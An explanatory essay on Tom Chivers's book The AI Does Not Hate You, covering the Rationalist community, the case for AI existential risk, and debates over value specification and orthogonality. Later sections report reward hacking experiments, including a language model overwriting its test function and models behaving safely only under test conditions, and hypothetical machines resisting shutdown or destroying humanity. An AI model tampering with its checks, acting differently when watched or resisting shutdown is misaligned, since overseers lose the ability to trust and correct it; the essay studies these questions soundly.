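# Tom Chivers's The AI Does Not Hate You (2019): how it explains the case that AI is dangerous

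## The book, its author and the people it describes

*The AI Does Not Hate You*, subtitled *Superintelligence, Rationality and the Race to Save the World*, is a book for general readers by the British science journalist Tom Chivers. It is about the fear that a machine far more intelligent than people could cause human extinction, and the internet community that did much to spread that fear. Weidenfeld & Nicolson published the hardback in London on 13 June 2019, according to Schweitzer Online. The title comes from a sentence by Eliezer Yudkowsky, the American writer at the centre of that community. The paperback is titled *The Rationalist's Guide to the Galaxy*.

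In a passage from *The AI Does Not Hate You* (2019) that the economics blog Marginal Revolution reprinted, Chivers writes that he does not think AI is "definitely going to destroy humanity", but also does not think the outcome "so unlikely we can ignore it". He sees a "small but non-negligible probability" that people will one day look back and credit Yudkowsky, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom and their circle with having saved the world. That would require both that the danger was real and that they averted it, so his estimate of the danger alone must be at least as high.

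### The author

Chivers has a first-class degree in philosophy from the University of Liverpool and a master's from the Centre of Medical Law and Ethics at King's College London, according to The Transmitter's profile *Tom Chivers*. He worked at the Daily Telegraph for seven years from 2007, then wrote about science for BuzzFeed UK from 2015 to 2018. He is known largely for explaining statistics. The Royal Statistical Society's *Stats excellence in journalism awards 2018* (2018) lists him as the winner of its "Explaining the facts" category for a BuzzFeed article on alcohol and health. The judges liked how the article handled causality and risk. The society had highly commended him for the same prize the year before.

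Chivers came to the subject around 2014, when he reviewed Bostrom's *Superintelligence* for the Telegraph and some of the people who shared Bostrom's worry emailed him. Two years later he interviewed Yudkowsky for an article on AlphaGo, the program that had just beaten the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go, and a literary agent suggested a book. The Bookseller reported that Weidenfeld & Nicolson won the British and Commonwealth rights in a three-way auction, under the working title *The Rationalists: Artificial Intelligence and the Geeks Who Want to Save the World*. Chivers told readers of the Effective Altruism Forum in 2021 that when BuzzFeed UK cut jobs in late 2017, he took voluntary redundancy because he had a book to write, and might well have lost the job anyway.

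### The Rationalists

The people in that working title are a loose community, strongest in the San Francisco area, that grew up around Yudkowsky's blog posts and the website LessWrong. They have no connection with Descartes or the other seventeenth-century philosophers known as rationalists. They use "rationality" to mean both coming to true beliefs and acting in ways that achieve one's aims.

The rationalist community has its roots in transhumanism, the movement of people who hope to escape ageing and other human limits through technology. In *Extropia's Children Redux*, Evans (2023) traces the community, and much of the present debate on AI risk, to an obscure mailing list of the 1990s. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of the rationality community*, Yudkowsky wrote the first version of his essay "Staring into the Singularity" in November 1996. The singularity is a supposed moment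 when machine intelligence exceeds human understanding. The first message on his own mailing list, SL4 (short for "Shock Level Four"), followed on 6 February 2000. Its members discussed superintelligent AI and threats to human survival. The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was founded in July 2000.

The book moves from machines to human reasoning, as Yudkowsky did. LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong* attributes his move to frustration. He thought that the people on his list reasoned badly, and he tried without success to teach them Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability when new evidence comes in. He then went largely quiet to work on AI safety himself, but made less progress than he wanted. By this account, he began teaching rationality, including writing about bias and clear thinking, in the hope of building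 a community that would keep producing AI safety researchers and leave him free to do research.

Yudkowsky taught through blog posts. In November 2006 he and the economist Robin Hanson became the main contributors to a group blog, Overcoming Bias, and an early list of its contributors also includes Bostrom. In February 2009 Yudkowsky used his posts, known as the Sequences, to start LessWrong. The site was busiest between 2011 and 2013, with more than 15,000 page views a day at its peak. From about 2013 many core members drifted away to offline groups in California and to their own blogs, and activity was lowest in 2016 and 2017. Chivers was therefore preparing his book when the community had just outgrown the website where it formed. In *Book Review*, the computer scientist Aaronson calls the book the first book-length study of the modern Rationalists and notes that it draws on in-person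 conversations with many of the leading figures.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* (2014) brought the worry to a much larger public. Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, describes it as an academic book, published by Oxford University Press, about the future of AI and the risks it may pose to civilisation. Poole, reviewing Chivers in the Spectator, says that it popularised the modern version of the problem. Impett, in the New Left Review essay *Prometheus Wired*, says that public talk of humanity's self-destruction began to turn from nuclear war and ecological collapse towards AI with the book's success. Chivers gives the Rationalists more of the credit, saying in the passage on Marginal Revolution that they made the idea mainstream. Nobody has measured who persuaded whom, and the two influences may be impossible to separate because Bostrom had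 been writing on the same blog as Yudkowsky.

### How the book divides its pages

The retitled paperback has an introduction and 42 short chapters in nine parts, according to the contents page reproduced by Barnes & Noble. The text runs to 272 pages before the acknowledgements. Subtracting each part's starting page from the next part's gives its share of those pages.

| Part | Chapters | Pages | Share of text |
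|---|---|---|---|
| Introduction | – | 12 | 4% |
| 1. Introductions | 1–2 | 20 | 7% |
| 2. The Paperclip Apocalypse | 3–17 | 84 | 31% |
| 3. The Ways of Bayes | 18–20 | 26 | 10% |
| 4. Biases | 21–27 | 22 | 8% |
| 5. Raising the Sanity Waterline | 28–31 | 18 | 7% |
| 6. Decline and Diaspora | 32–33 | 14 | 5% |
| 7. Dark Sides | 34–37 | 30 | 11% |
| 8. Doing Good Better | 38–39 | 24 | 9% |
| 9. The Base Rate of the Apocalypse | 40–42 | 22 | 8% |

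The case that AI is dangerous fills Part 2, a little under a third of the book. Two later chapters, "EA and AI" and "What are they doing to stop the AI apocalypse?", return to it and bring the total to about 40 per cent. (EA is effective altruism, a movement closely tied to the Rationalists. Its members try to work out by evidence and calculation how to do the most good.) Parts 3 to 5, another quarter of the text, teach probability and the common errors of human judgement. Most of the rest describes the Rationalist community and its charitable wing, including chapters on whether the community is a cult, on feminism and on the neoreactionaries, a far-right fringe.

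Weidenfeld & Nicolson advertised the book as being about AI risk but "more importantly" about a community, and the page counts support this description. The technical argument has little room. Part 2 covers the history of AI, forecasts of its arrival, the problem of goals, self-improvement and the idea of locking a dangerous machine in a box, in chapters that average under six pages.

### The terms of the argument

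An artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a machine that can do all the mental tasks a human can. *Mind of its own* (2019), a Church Times review of the book, defines it in almost those words. A pocket calculator does arithmetic better than its owner but can do nothing else. An AGI would have the breadth of an ordinary office worker, who can do sums, write a letter of complaint, plan a holiday and learn a new card game.

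A superintelligence is a machine far more capable than humans in practically every field. A chess program on a phone now easily beats any human player. A superintelligence would have the same advantage in medicine, law, engineering and persuasion, all in one machine. Chivers's literary agency, Janklow & Nesbit, suggested in an early description of *The AI Does Not Hate You* that such a machine might be as far above people as people are above nematode worms.

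An existential risk is a risk that humanity will go extinct or that its future will be permanently ruined. A war that killed a tenth of humanity would be horrific but not an existential catastrophe, because the survivors could rebuild.

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants only as a means to another goal. A woman who buys train tickets to visit her sister wants them only for the visits, and would stop buying them if her sister moved in next door. When the agent is a machine, "wants" means that it picks actions according to how well they serve some result, and doesn't imply that it has feelings.

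A utility function gives each outcome a score, and the agent chooses the action with the highest average score, weighting each outcome by its probability. For someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella, staying dry with free hands might score 10, staying dry while carrying an umbrella 8, and getting soaked 0. If the chance of rain is 30 per cent, leaving the umbrella at home averages 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, and carrying it gives a certain 8, so the person takes it. At 10 per cent, leaving it averages 9, so the person goes without. Anything the function omits, such as the comfort of a friend who has no umbrella, has no effect on the choice, however accurate the calculation.

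### The argument in five steps

Chivers himself made the case that AI is dangerous in *Maybe the Rationalists are right*, an article of about a thousand words for The Irish Times that accompanied the book in 2019. The article and the chapters of Part 2 share a line of reasoning but present it in different orders.

1. AGI is possible, and somebody will probably build it. Most AI researchers, Chivers reports, think it only a matter of time.
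2. It may quickly surpass us. A machine as clever as people would presumably be as good as people at programming AIs, and so could improve itself.
3. Its goals may not be ours. The machine will pursue what its makers specified, which may differ from what they meant.
4. It will want resources and survival. These are useful instrumental goals for almost any final goal.
5. So it may destroy us without malice, because human beings stand in the way of something or are made of useful material.

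Steps 1 and 2 are about the machine's power, and steps 3 and 4 are about what it does with that power. The danger requires both, because a weak machine with a badly stated goal is a nuisance that somebody switches off, and a very powerful one with the right goal would bring about the future many Rationalists hope for, with disease and poverty gone and humanity spreading to the stars. Chivers supports the link between intelligence and power by pointing out that humans dominate the planet although they are only slightly cleverer than chimpanzees on any large scale of intelligence.

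Speed is a separate consideration within step 2. If a machine with the wrong goals took fifty years to outgrow its makers, they would have that long to notice the mistake. If it took days, the first attempt would have to succeed, and Chivers gives a chapter early in Part 2 to why "you have to get it right first time".

Each step depends on those before it, so doubts add up. A reader who gives every step an 80 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the conclusion a chance of about 33 per cent (0.8 to the fifth power). At 50 per cent a step, the figure is about 3 per cent. These numbers are only illustrations, but someone who doubts each step can still arrive at a risk that would be intolerable in an aeroplane.

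The newspaper article shortens the book's case, some parts more than others. It numbers only two reasons for worry, the sudden jump in step 2 and the drive for survival and resources in step 4. It supports step 3 with a comparison to a Disney cartoon and two anecdotes about programs that cheated. It does not answer the natural objection that a truly intelligent machine would know better than to pursue a foolish goal, though the book devotes a chapter to it. Chivers spends much of the remaining space on the worriers' credibility. He concedes that they are "a strange bunch", but points out that Bostrom's institute at Oxford and two of the three founders of the AI company DeepMind share their concern, and that the standard undergraduate textbook, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, spends several pages on the problem. Such support is a reason to hear the argument out, but it does not strengthen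 any of the five steps, except perhaps the first, because the opinion of people who build AI systems is evidence about what they can build.

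## Mickey Mouse's broom: machines that do exactly what they are told

Chivers wrote in The Irish Times that the people who worry about AI think a machine will carry out its programming faithfully, and that the programming may be wrong. When he told people he was writing about the dangers of AI, they would nod and say, "Like the Terminator." In the *Terminator* films a military computer network becomes conscious and turns on its makers, which Chivers said is not what those who worry about AI expect.

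His alternative is "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", the episode of Disney's *Fantasia* (1940) in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron for him. The broom fills it, keeps fetching water and floods the room. Mickey tries to stop it with an axe and fails. The broom is doing the job he gave it, without malice. The story illustrates the third step of Chivers's argument, that a machine's goals may not be ours. Value specification is the problem of stating a goal so that a machine pursuing it literally does what people wanted.

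Chivers used the broom in a 2018 article for UnHerd and again in the book, in a passage the Church Times printed as *AI* (2019). Nate Soares, then executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had already used the example in part of his talk at Google, *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome* (2017). He also told Nautilus that the cartoon is a much better illustration than the Terminator.

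### Why the broom does not stop

Soares imagines Mickey writing a computer program for the broom. The program uses a utility function to score outcomes, predicts the score that each available action would lead to, and picks an action with a high score. Chivers likewise describes the broom as a machine that maximises its expected utility.

The broom's score is 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is not. An action that leaves the cauldron full with probability *p* has an average score of 1 × *p* + 0 × (1 − *p*), which is *p*. So the broom gets the highest average score by making the cauldron as likely as possible to be full.

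After several trips the broom is 99.9 per cent sure that it has succeeded. It cannot be completely sure, because the cauldron might have a slow leak, or "full" might mean a little above the brim. Another bucket would make it 99.99 per cent sure. Stopping therefore scores 0.999 and fetching more water scores 0.9999. The difference is tiny, but the function gives no weight to anything else, including wet carpets and ruined books, so the broom goes back to the well.

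The next trip poses the same choice again. Suppose that each one removes nine-tenths of the remaining doubt:

| Extra trips | Chance that the cauldron is full | Average score | Gain from the latest trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9% | 0.999 | – |
| 1 | 99.99% | 0.9999 | 0.0009 |
| 2 | 99.999% | 0.99999 | 0.00009 |
| 3 | 99.9999% | 0.999999 | 0.000009 |

The gain shrinks but never reaches zero. Soares stresses that the goal looked modest at first. The score can never exceed 1, and Mickey did not offer a point per bucket, which would obviously have led to a flood. The goal becomes open-ended only because the broom maximises an average over uncertain outcomes and has resources to spare.

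Mickey could fix the function by subtracting 0.01 for every bucket of water that ends up on the floor. The next trip would then add 0.0009 and subtract 0.01, so the broom would stop. But he would have to anticipate the flooding, along with everything else a resourceful broom might do to gain the last fraction of a per cent, such as barricading the door against anyone who might tip the cauldron over. Soares quotes Stuart Russell on the general problem. If a machine optimises an objective that depends on only some of the variables in a situation, it will often push the others to extreme values, and people may care about one of those.

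A rule to stop at 99.9 per cent is no complete cure either, since it permits any action that reaches 99.9 per cent, including one that floods the house. What Soares wanted was a machine that gets the job done without trying too hard, and in 2017 he counted limited goals of this kind among the field's open problems. (The same arithmetic gives the broom a reason to resist the axe, a point that Chivers makes with a machine that plays chess.)

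All of this applies only to a machine that compares its possible actions by a fixed score and searches hard for the best one. A chess program does this within the game. That a general intelligence would do the same in the world at large is a further assumption, and the cartoon doesn't support it.

### The paperclip machine

The best-known example of a badly stated goal is a machine built to make paperclips. *Why an AI apocalypse could happen*, Mak's review for Reuters Breakingviews, quotes the book's version, in which the machine works to turn every atom in the solar system into paperclips, machines for making paperclips, or "computers that think about how best to manufacture paper clips". Chivers concludes that "thoroughly innocuous-seeming goals could be an existential threat".

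Here the score is the number of paperclips, which has no upper limit, so when the steel runs out the machine will use other matter. Asking for a thousand paperclips and no more may not be enough to prevent this kind of problem, as the broom shows. A machine programmed to be as sure as possible that it had made exactly a thousand could go on counting them for ever, and build better instruments to count them with.

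In Chivers's telling, somebody programmed the machine to make paperclips. LessWrong's page on the thought experiment, *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, describes a machine that fills the universe with molecular squiggles in the shape of paperclips. Nobody would ask for those, so the goal would have to come from something other than an instruction. Soares suggests in his talk that it could come from training, and he compares this to evolution. Natural selection favoured humans only for passing on their genes, yet it produced creatures who care about love, good food and beauty and who use birth control. Similarly, a machine trained to score well could acquire a goal that matches its makers' goal during training and departs from it later. The story of the broom doesn't illustrate this danger, which would remain even if Mickey had written a perfect scoring function.

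### Programs that cheated

Chivers says that "small hints" of the problem are already visible, and gives two examples. Both come from *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), which collects first-hand anecdotes from researchers who breed computer programs. The researcher writes a fitness function, which scores each program. The computer copies the high scorers with random changes, scores the copies, and repeats this for many generations.

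The first program played noughts and crosses in a 1997 competition for a graduate class at the University of Texas at Austin. Players needed five in a row on an infinite board. Most students submitted programs that searched through possible moves, but one entry was an evolved neural network that encoded moves in a way that let it choose squares enormously far away. It won many games by immediately choosing such a square. The opposing programs expanded the board they held in memory to include the distant square, ran out of memory, crashed and forfeited. Chivers writes that the move was "billions of squares away", but Lehman and colleagues say only that it was "very, very far away".

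The second case involved GenProg, a system that repairs faulty software by evolution. Its fitness function was the number of tests that a repaired program passed. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Labs gave it a sorting program that sometimes put numbers in the wrong order, and tests that checked whether the output was in order. GenProg made the program return an empty list every time, which passed the tests because an empty list has nothing out of order.

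Chivers told this story correctly in UnHerd. A year later, in The Irish Times, he wrote that the program hacked into the target files and deleted the lists, which mixes the story up with a separate experiment. In that experiment, the fitness function rewarded programs whose output matched the correct answers, which were stored in text files. One program deleted the files when it ran. The scoring routine then had nothing to compare, so it gave perfect scores to that program and all the others. According to Mak, the book includes the text-file case, so the mix-up may appear only in the newspaper.

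The empty list closely matches the broom. The testers wanted sorted numbers but asked only for numbers that were not out of order, and an empty list met that request. The noughts-and-crosses player fits less well. Lehman and colleagues list it under software bugs rather than badly chosen fitness functions. The student wanted the program to win, and the weakness was in the other students' programs.

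A less famous case in the collection shows how a repaired goal can fail again. Peter Krcah tried to breed simulated creatures that could jump. He first scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached, and some turned out to be motionless towers. He then scored them by how far the block that had started lowest rose from the ground. Some very tall creatures now scored nearly ten times better than before. Each was a heavy head on a long thin pole, and instead of jumping it toppled over and somersaulted, which swung its foot high into the air.

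These stories show that the problem exists but not how common it is, because the editors picked 32 anecdotes out of 90 submissions as a "greatest hits" collection. They do think the most common surprise in their field is probably a mismatch between what researchers meant to select for and what they actually selected for. In the GenProg cases, though, the researchers noticed the trick, changed the scoring or banned the behaviour, and eventually got working software.

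Chivers also makes the programs sound cleverer than they were. He writes that the sorter "realised" it could cheat, but random changes produced a program that happened to score well, and the computer kept it. He asks readers to imagine a more powerful version that is told to cure cancer and finds it quicker to wipe out humanity with nuclear weapons. That machine would need to understand the world and make long plans, which none of the evolved programs could do. The anecdotes support the claim that a process that searches hard enough for high scores can find ways to get them that its designers didn't intend, but they aren't evidence about what a planning machine would do.

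### Do language models already know what people mean?

Chivers published the book before most people had used a language model, a system that learns from a huge body of text to produce more text. By 2023 such models could do roughly what a person wanted even when the request was loosely worded. If asked to fill a cauldron, they could explain that one should stop before the room floods. Matthew Barnett based an objection to MIRI on this ability in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023).

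Barnett says a helper can fail in two ways. Its instructions may not capture what you want, or it may not want to follow them. He argues that MIRI's writers used to present both problems as hard for AI, and he cites Soares's broom, which floods the room by following its instructions literally. In his view GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, went a long way towards solving the first problem. It gave reasonable answers to ethical questions and usually did what he intended rather than what he literally said. He thought one could therefore describe an outcome to such a model, ask whether it was good, and use the answer as a scoring function about as reliable as an ordinary person's judgement. He did not expect near-future AI systems to fail badly at filling a cauldron.

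MIRI's side replies that Barnett has missed the point of the stories. As he summarizes their position, the argument was always about whether a machine would care about human values, not whether it could understand them, since a superintelligence obviously could. The slogan is "the genie knows but doesn't care". Soares has said that most of the problem is directing a powerful mind at any goal at all, and that choosing the goal is a smaller part.

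The written record partly supports both sides. In its 2017 technical agenda, which Barnett quotes, MIRI wrote that a system clever enough to work out the intended goals must also be built to pursue them. People know that evolution "intended" sex for reproduction, and they use contraceptives anyway. MIRI had thus drawn the distinction six years before the dispute. But in the same document, it called it implausible, if not impossible, to write out people's full intentions in a form that a machine can read, even for simple tasks. Barnett claims that a legible, usable means of judging outcomes arrived earlier and more easily than MIRI's writing implied, though he says he doesn't accuse MIRI of predicting machines with no grasp of human values. Rob Bensinger of MIRI has conceded part of Barnett's claim, saying that he and Yudkowsky did not expect such skill with language so early.

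Chivers's wording is easier to criticize than Soares's. In The Irish Times he writes that an AI will do exactly what we tell it, but could "interpret" the instruction in terrible ways because it is not human. Soares's broom applies a formula rather than interpreting an instruction, and it would keep applying the formula even if it understood that Mickey hated the result. A machine that misread plain requests would be a poor assistant, and the worry about misinterpretation has become less convincing over time.

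The remaining disagreement is about motives and pressure. On motives, Barnett wrote in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform* that GPT-4 might conceivably understand morality without caring about it, but he finds the simpler explanation more plausible, that good behaviour learned in training carries over to new situations. He adds that easy success with GPT-4 does not guarantee success with machines smarter than people. MIRI remains unconvinced, and a key point of *The Problem* (2024), the longer statement of its position, is that superintelligent AI is very likely to pursue the wrong goals.

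Optimisation pressure is a problem for Barnett's proposal even if the model is honest. Suppose a model misjudges one outcome in ten thousand. Hardly anybody would notice in conversation. But if a planner uses the model to score a million plans, about a hundred of the scores will be wrong, and if one of them rates a terrible plan as superb, the planner will select it. An average person's judgement may be good enough for giving advice but too weak to be the target of a powerful search.

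### Reward hacking in current models

Researchers cannot tell from conversation whether a model acts on what it understands. To find out, they need situations in which the model can score well without doing what the request plainly means, and training provides many of them. AI companies now train language models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a program or another model grades the attempts, and the training makes highly graded behaviour more likely. Specification gaming that arises this way is called reward hacking. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section assessing a new model for "specification gaming, cheating and overreach".

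*Steering RL Training*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes an experiment similar to the story of the faulty sorter. The researchers rewarded Qwen3-4B, a small language model from Alibaba, for solving programming puzzles, but left a loophole that let it overwrite the function that tested its answers. Nobody told it to cheat or trained it on examples of cheating. In every run they observed, it was cheating within about 80 to 100 training steps, and in the final evaluation it cheated 79 per cent of the time. Unlike the evolved programs that Chivers describes, Qwen3-4B could follow plain language, but this did not prevent it from cheating once training rewarded cheating.

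This is good evidence that a flawed score can override an obvious intention, which is the core of the broom story. Other parts of the story fit less well. The broom does exactly what Mickey told it, but the researchers asked Qwen3-4B to solve puzzles and it satisfied the grader instead, so a user would reasonably call it disobedient. The broom also carries far too much water, whereas a reward hacker avoids the work, as if the broom had painted a waterline near the brim of an empty cauldron. Experiments on cheating have little bearing on the arithmetic of 99.9 per cent, which predicts endless extra effort.

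Better models may not cheat less, even if they understand more. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes four "vulnerability games", training tasks with deliberate loopholes. In one, the researchers wrote harmful and harmless requests in different styles, and models learned to behave safely under test conditions but not in more realistic ones. More capable models exploited loopholes more often, even as they got better at the real tasks. Because the researchers planted the loopholes, the work shows what models will learn when a loophole exists but doesn't measure how many loopholes ordinary training contains.

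Cheating on a particular test could be a narrow habit, like a pupil's trick for one kind of exam question. A general aim of pleasing whatever does the grading would be more worrying, and it is hard to detect because in most tasks the same behaviour satisfies both the grader and the user. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this broader tendency in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, which includes experiments where completing a task conflicts with honesty. A model that cared about its grade for its own sake would be closer to Soares's account of human beings and their genes than to Mickey's badly worded order, because nobody would have asked it to care about the grade.

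A penalty for cheating can fail in the same way as a reward. Lehman and colleagues describe a case from the work of Charles Ofria, a computer scientist at Michigan State University. Ofria wanted to stop his digital organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster, so he tested each mutant separately and deleted any that had speeded up. The organisms evolved to recognise the test and stop copying while it lasted. This required no wish to deceive him, because the penalty fell only on what the test could detect. Such a failure is harder to see than the water on Mickey's floor. When Ofria gave the test the same varied inputs as the organisms' normal environment, they evolved to perform the tasks that speeded up copying only some of the time, so some slipped through by chance. He eventually succeeded by tracking copying rates down each line of descent and removing any organism that would have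 outpaced its ancestors.

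## "You can be intelligent, and still want to do stupid things": why cleverness need not bring good goals

In chapter 9, "You can be intelligent, and still want to do stupid things", Chivers answers the objection that a clever enough machine would be safe even with a badly stated goal, because it would notice the mistake. The chapter's title is a plain-language version of Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, the claim that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal.

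In *FLASHPOINTS #10*, Leslie (2023) asked Chivers why an AI would want to destroy people. Chivers said people often wonder why such a clever machine wouldn't realise its makers didn't want the result. He answered that "it doesn't care what you want". It cares about raising a number, and there is "no ghost in the machine" to tell it to care about something else. But people have no ghost in them either, and they sometimes change their goals, so critics of the thesis think a sufficiently intelligent program might do the same.

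### Bostrom's thesis

Bostrom wrote in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), "Intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary." Orthogonal axes meet at right angles, so a point can move along one without moving along the other. He claimed that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go with "more or less any final goal".

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, which doesn't include wisdom or decency. This definition makes the thesis easier to accept, because skill at finding means is useful whatever the end. For example, a good route planner will find the quickest way to a hospital or to a bank that its user intends to rob.

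The words "more or less" allow for exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal. A clever mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay clever for long if it could alter itself. Neither exception rules out one of Bostrom's examples, a brilliant machine whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

The idea owes much to the Scottish philosopher David Hume, who thought that beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act. Someone who believes the shop is open goes there only if she wants something from it. Hume concluded in 1739 that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on one's finger. If he was right, a machine could learn every fact, including facts about what is good, without acquiring any particular goal.

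Bostrom draws on Hume but says the thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong. Even if some beliefs do motivate by themselves, a machine might have other desires strong enough to override them, or might be highly intelligent without ever forming those beliefs. It might even work so differently from people that it has nothing resembling beliefs and desires.

Bostrom also separates intelligence from rationality. The British philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future as most people do, except that he doesn't care what happens to him on any future Tuesday. He would choose agony on a future Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom doesn't take a position on that, but points out that the man could still be superb at planning, and that planning ability is what matters for predicting what a machine could do to the world.

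### Possible machines and the machines people build

Popular accounts of AI risk tend to run three claims together:

- A superintelligence with stupid or terrible goals is possible.
- Such goals are likely, because most possible goals take no account of human welfare.
- The methods that people use to build AI will produce a machine with such goals.

Bostrom's thesis is only that a clever machine with bad goals is possible. He adds in a footnote that giving a superintelligence some chosen goal might still be hard in practice. Chivers's chapter title, with its "can", also claims only that such a machine is possible. That is enough to answer anyone who thinks a clever machine must be good. But the book's argument is about machines that people will actually build, so it also needs at least a serious chance that their methods will produce bad goals.

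Counting possible goals does not show that an AI is likely to have bad ones. Most ways of arranging a pile of bricks make a heap, yet bricklayers reliably build walls, because they don't choose arrangements at random. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes a "switcheroo" from the possibility of unfriendly AI to its likelihood, which it says exaggerates the danger. Bostrom himself goes beyond possibility in his orthogonality paper, where he says that an AI with a simple goal, such as counting sand, would be easier to create than one with humanlike values. That is a claim about engineering, and the orthogonality thesis does not support it. It was plausible when people expected programmers to write goals by hand, but it is less obviously true of language models, which learn from human writing.

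An argument about the methods used to build AI has to rest on how training works. In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, the philosopher Dung points to reinforcement learning, which can make a system excellent at earning almost any reward, even points in a video game that it collects by circling endlessly. Dung takes the reward to determine the system's final goal, which is doubtful because Soares's comparison with evolution suggests that a trained system may end up wanting something other than what its training rewarded. Dung also leaves open whether designers could use an arbitrary reward to produce a superintelligence's broad abilities.

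Yudkowsky and Soares rely heavily on the comparison with evolution in their book for general readers, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Kraus (2025) objects that evolution had no engineers to pause the process, test the results and make changes. This is a real difference, but engineers can correct only the faults their tests reveal. Kraus treats the difficulty of giving a superintelligence good goals as an open question.

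### The researcher who found the premise silly

One AI researcher whom Chivers interviewed thought "the basic premise of an intelligent thing destroying the world was silly" and did not fit the meaning of the word "intelligence". Poole quotes him, without naming him, in The Spectator Australia's *Could AI enslave humanity before it destroys it entirely?* (2019).

Poole answers by pointing to the damage that human beings, the only intelligent things so far able to alter the world, are doing to it. The example shows that intelligence and destruction can go together. It is weaker evidence about how a single mind chooses its goals, because much of the damage comes from billions of people acting separately, few of whom want it.

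The objection also depends on defining "intelligent" to include having sensible aims. By that definition, a machine that wrecked the world would not count as intelligent. But it could still predict, plan, invent and persuade better than anyone, and those abilities would make it dangerous whatever we called it.

A better version of the objection is that the abilities themselves tend to bring good goals. The philosopher Peter Railton, whose work Dung discusses, suggests that learning to respond to facts and learning to respond to moral considerations may depend on each other. He cites the cognitive deficits of psychopaths as evidence. If he is right, machines that became generally intelligent would tend to become moral too. A bad superintelligence would still be possible, but we would have much less reason to expect one.

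Dung replies, much as MIRI's side did to Barnett, that understanding morality is different from caring about it. So the link Railton proposes could fail, but we would need evidence about real systems to know how often.

### Two meanings of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the standard argument uses "intelligence" in two senses. When its defenders say that a superintelligence would escape human control, they mean general intelligence, like that of humans but greater. When they say that intelligence can go with any goal, they mean instrumental intelligence, the ability to achieve whatever goal one has been given. Müller and Cannon accept both claims but deny that they can be combined, because the word changes meaning between them.

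Müller and Cannon use the example of AlphaGo+++, an imaginary, much stronger Go program. In the usual stories, such a program works out that it cannot win if somebody turns it off, and that killing everyone would improve its chances. To reach that conclusion, it must think about the world beyond the board, as an adult does when she decides to let a small child win at chess. They ask why a machine that could do this would never question whether winning at Go is worth it. They accept that a purely instrumental AI could do great damage, but they do not think it would be the superintelligence of the standard argument.

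The mathematician Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that the argument needs only instrumental intelligence. A superintelligence could consider whether its goal was a good one, but it would have to judge by the standard it has, which is its present goal. A paperclip machine considering whether to preserve ecosystems instead would choose whichever goal led to more paperclips, and that would almost always be the goal it had.

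He describes an exception in which a more powerful AI captures the paperclip machine and orders it to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems. The captor will maintain a mountain of a hundred thousand trillion paperclips if the machine obeys, but will destroy the machine and every paperclip it can find if the machine refuses. The machine rewrites its goal because obeying will leave more paperclips in existence.

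In Häggström's story, all of the machine's reasoning, even about its own goals, serves a goal. This answers the charge of ambiguity, but it does not prove that real machines would reason this way. The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked him why the machine could not recognise a worthier goal and switch to it. Häggström answered that a machine that did so would never have had paperclips as its final goal. He admits that this is somewhat circular, since it assumes that a machine can have a stable final goal, which is part of the theory he is defending. People may not have a stable final goal. Häggström thinks they change their minds partly because they are confused about what they want, but a machine trained on human writing could be confused too.

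### Could a machine discover that it is wrong?

Häggström also takes "better" in his reply to mean better by the machine's own standard. Moral realists hold that some moral statements are true whatever anyone thinks or wants, and a superintelligence ought to be good at discovering truths. If it is true that killing everyone is wrong, the machine might discover this and refrain.

Häggström takes this possibility seriously but thinks it depends on three demanding conditions. Objective moral truths must exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent must be able to learn them, and knowing them must compel it to act on them. He calls the combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order".

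The link between knowing and acting comes from moral internalism, the view that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be right has some motivation to do it. Dung cites a 2020 survey of specialists in metaethics, the study of what morality is, in which 65 per cent accepted or leaned towards realism and 41 per cent accepted or leaned towards internalism. If the two views were independent, about 27 per cent would hold both. Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so the true figure is probably lower. Many internalists also hold weaker versions of the view, in which other motives can outweigh the moral one or only psychologically normal people have to feel it.

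Dung argues that even the strong version offers no protection, because it is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement. Strong internalists usually accept that a professor of ethics could give excellent advice and feel no inclination to follow it, but they deny that she would be sincerely judging anything to be right. They would say the same of a machine that called killing wrong and then turned everybody into paperclips. Saying so would not make the machine any less dangerous. A realist could still claim that grasping moral truths changes what any mind wants, but that is a claim about cause and effect and would need its own evidence.

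Even a moral superintelligence might not spare humanity. Häggström recalls a passage in *Superintelligence* where Bostrom considers whether the right thing to do might be to maximise pleasure. A machine acting on this would turn matter, including human brains, into whatever arrangement produced the most pleasure per kilogram. Häggström doubts the Tall Order but gives it some probability, which lowers the risk without removing it. If someone gives it a 20 per cent chance and trusts the true morality to protect people, their estimate of the risk falls by a fifth.

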